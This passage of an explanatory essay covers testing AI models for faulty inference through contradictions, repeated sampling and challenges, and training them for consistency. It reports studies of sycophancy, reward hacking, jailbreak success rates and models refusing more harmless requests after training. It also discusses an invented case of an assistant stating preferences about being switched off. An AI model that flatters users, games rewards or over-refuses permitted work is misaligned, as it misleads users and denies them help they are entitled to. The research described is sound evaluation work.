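The second test counts for more because a surviving conflict is seven times as likely with a flaw as without one, while the original contradiction was only 2.25 times as likely. Showing the assistant the same two statements again would add much less, and under greedy selection it would add nothing new, because the second reply is bound to match the first. Multiplying the odds by seven again, which would raise the chance of a flaw to about 96%, would therefore count the same evidence twice.

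The result also depends on flawed assistants keeping their bad inferences. If they abandon them so easily that only 15% of their conflicts remain, a remaining conflict raises the chance of a flaw from 36% to only 46%.

### The two answers about switching off

To test the invented switch-off case, we first give the assistant each user's whole conversation 100 times. Suppose it answers "I don't mind" 61 times to the first and 57 times to the second (these counts are also invented). Then the difference between the conversations has no detectable effect, and the two users got different answers by chance.

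If the counts are 95 and 10, chance can't explain the difference, and we should move sentences between the conversations to see which ones change the answer. The answer may change when we add the second user's remark that the replacement gives dangerous medical advice, which would be a good reason to answer differently. If it changes when we add "I'd hate to lose you", the assistant was probably deferring to the user. If it changes when we add the opening of the story about a ship's computer, the likely cause is a change of persona. And if "shut down" gets one answer and "switched off" another, with nothing else changed, the cause is the wording.

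To test the forced choice, we swap the options so that A means disconnection. If the assistant still picks A, it was choosing based on the position of the options.

Then we show the assistant both answers in a new conversation, without hinting that either is wrong, and ask whether both can be true. It might resolve the conflict by saying that it would prefer to continue but won't object, or it might withdraw one answer. We would have evidence of faulty inference if, however we worded the question, it maintained both that it had no preference and that it preferred to continue, and saw no conflict between them. Even then, we would have to check its behavior to rule out an inaccurate self-report.

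Repeating the question has a limitation here, because nobody knows the right answer. Hägele and colleagues point out that steady error is defined only relative to a target. If an assistant said "I don't mind" 100 times out of 100, we would know that the answer was stable but not that it was true.

### Showing a model both statements

Pointing out the conflict was the most informative test in the invented calculation, but how real models respond depends heavily on how we point it out. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, took multiple-choice questions on which language models disagreed and showed each model another model's answer. In one version, the opposing answer came in a follow-up message from a user. In the other, the model saw its own answer and the opposing one side by side and had to choose the more accurate.

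The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, accepted the opposing answer more often when it came from a user. The difference is unlikely to be random because the experimenters used greedy selection. Accepting the opposing answer wasn't always a mistake, since the model's original answer was wrong in about half the cases. But the question and the competing answers were the same in both versions, so only the user's apparent endorsement could justify the difference, and that is weak evidence about a logic puzzle.

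Detailed reasoning also made the models more likely to give in, even when its conclusion was wrong. Casual remarks swayed them more than formal critiques did. A fair test should therefore present both statements side by side in neutral language, with equal support for each.

Models also differ in how easily they give up an answer when challenged. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four models 200 questions in reasoning and mathematics, then replied "You are wrong!" whether or not the answer was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 131 correct answers to 49, GPT-5.2 from 133 to 114, and Gemini 3 Pro from 169 to 166. If Sonnet 4.5 drops a statement after an objection like this, we learn little about why it made the statement. Gemini's small loss is more encouraging, though a model that never changed its answers, even the wrong ones, would show no loss.

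Asking the model about the conflict directly is also important, because a model that doesn't mention a contradiction may still be able to recognise it. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested models with two incompatible instructions. When the experimenters asked whether a model could satisfy both, it acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses. When they only asked it to carry out the task, it acknowledged the conflict in 22%, mentioned some tension in another 36%, and mentioned nothing in 42%. *ConInstruct* (2025) likewise found that models could detect conflicting instructions but usually didn't mention them.

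Asking directly whether two things conflict also has a weakness, since the question may suggest that they do. The *ConInstruct* experiments included instructions without any conflict to see how often models reported one anyway, and a test of an assistant's own statements needs the same control. These two studies are only indirect evidence here, because recognising that a user has asked for incompatible things is different from recognising one's own mistake.

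### Comparing repeated answers

Researchers also use disagreement between answers to detect errors. Saadat and Nemzer describe self-consistency, a 2022 method in which a model works through the same question several times and the experimenter takes the most common answer. It is based on the idea that separate attempts are more likely to agree on the right answer than on any one wrong answer. The method significantly improved accuracy in mathematics and common-sense reasoning.

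GPT-5 mini's answers in Cicek and colleagues' test let us estimate how well this detects errors. When its ten answers about a hypothesis disagreed, a little under half of them were wrong, compared with about 16% when all ten agreed. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but someone who checked only the inconsistent answers would miss most of the mistakes, because the model usually repeated a mistake all ten times.

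The method is even weaker with few attempts. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three attempts will all agree about 73% of the time, and ten will all agree about 35%.

Alternatively, a researcher can ask the model whether its answer is correct and measure the probability it gives to "yes". Saurav Kadavath and others, cited by Saadat and Nemzer, found that this probability tracks accuracy to some extent in sufficiently large models. It can flag some doubtful answers without repeated attempts, though a model can also give "yes" a high probability when its answer is wrong.

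### Training for consistency

If contradictions cause trouble, developers could train models not to produce them. Since scoring each answer separately misses such conflicts, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose scoring related answers together. For two related questions $x_1$ and $x_2$, with answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, a function φ gives 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. Training then tries to maximise

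$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\right]$$

where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual score for good answers, and λ sets how much consistency matters. The two questions might be identical except for the user's stated opinion, in which case the answers should match. Or they might be about logically related facts, in which case a change to one answer should carry over to the other.

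The method takes little work because, for many such relations, nobody has to supply the right answer. For the same reason, φ alone has bad solutions, such as a model that avoids contradictions by saying almost nothing definite. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend combining φ with training for helpfulness. The preference ladders, which Ajayi and colleagues hope will provide a training signal, have the same problem because a model that always answers "A" gets a perfect score on them.

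Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two forms of consistency training in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, and a jailbreak is text designed to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Both forms start with a clean prompt and a wrapped version that adds a misleading cue, such as "I like answer A". Output training teaches the model to answer the wrapped prompt as it answered the clean one. Activation training makes the network's internal activity on the wrapped prompt resemble its activity on the clean one, over the closing text that the two prompts share.

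The figures below show how often the models avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested:

| Model | Before | Output training | Activation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The gains were large for the two Gemma models and small for Gemini, which had less room to improve. On one jailbreak test, output training reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, while activation training reduced it only to 52.2%. But output training also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests that looked suspicious. On one set, it answered 73.1% of them, down from 98.1%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding such requests to the training data would fix this.

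In the same study, output training on sycophancy moved Gemma 3 4B's internal activity for the two kinds of prompt further apart, even as its answers became more alike. A model may process two prompts differently while giving them the same answer, so its consistency is not enough to infer its reasoning.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) cites a later reinforcement learning method by Imran and others that doesn't need exactly matched pairs of prompts.

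Consistency training can also make a model's descriptions of itself match its behaviour more closely. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) first tested this on a task where they could check the result exactly. They taught a model to imitate the tosses of 100 named coins, each biased towards heads or tails, but told it the bias of only half of them. They then rewarded it for stating biases that matched its own tosses for 40 of the others. They measured the match with R², which is 1 for perfect agreement and negative if guessing the average every time would do better. R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65 for those 40 coins and from 0.24 to 0.64 for the remaining ten, so the model also became better at reporting its behaviour on coins it had not been rewarded for describing.

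They then had a small Llama model describe how it handled various kinds of sensitive request. Another model used the descriptions to write requests that Llama should refuse. Llama refused 36% of these requests at first, and 92% after training that changed its descriptions to fit its behaviour. When they changed its behaviour to fit its descriptions, the success rate of harmful requests on a standard test fell from 15% to 0.5%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1% to 10%.

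In early attempts, models often ended up reporting that they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. Almost any behaviour fits such a vague rule, so the descriptions were consistent but useless for prediction. To prevent this, the experimenters asked for specific conditions and used a panel of judges with different ethical outlooks, who would probably disagree about how to apply a vague rule.

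### Consistent and still wrong

Output training copies the model's answer to the clean prompt, whether or not that answer is good. Irpan and colleagues warn that this could make a model consistently unsafe. For the jailbreak training, they kept only requests that the model had refused in their clean form.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when a model starts out with a fault. They deliberately trained 108 models to misbehave in one of four ways and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Some of the models had learned from examples in which a user proposed a correct answer to a sum and the model confirmed it. They went on to confirm wrong answers too, such as a user's claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8. (It is 6.)

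Consistency training reduced this sycophancy in only 25% of runs, but it reduced reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task, in 63%. Activation training lowered reward hacking by 55 percentage points on average but raised sycophancy by 19 points. Unlike the ordinary models that Irpan and colleagues used, these models often gave sycophantic answers even to clean prompts, so the training gave them a bad example to copy.

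Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that appear erratically and strengthens stable ones. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of praise and agreement, while the reward hacking took many forms. This explanation fits most of the results, but retraining models on single answers of their own, without choosing between several, also reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs, so some of the improvement did not come from agreement between answers. The increase in sycophancy was close to zero in Llama models that had already been trained as assistants, so finished products may be less at risk. The experimenters also created the faults themselves, and natural faults may respond differently.

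Researchers could also run the tests in the table on models with known faults to replace invented figures, such as the 70% and 10%, with measured ones.

Consistency training makes agreement between answers weaker evidence of sound reasoning. With the invented rates from earlier, getting through the first test without a contradiction lowers an assistant's chance of having a lasting flaw from 20% to 4%. Suppose developers then train all the assistants for consistency, which cuts the rate of contradiction to 20% in those with the flaw and 10% in those without it, but repairs none of the flaws. Getting through the same test now lowers the chance of a flaw only from 20% to 18%. To find the remaining flaws, a tester would have to compare the answers with known facts instead of with one another.
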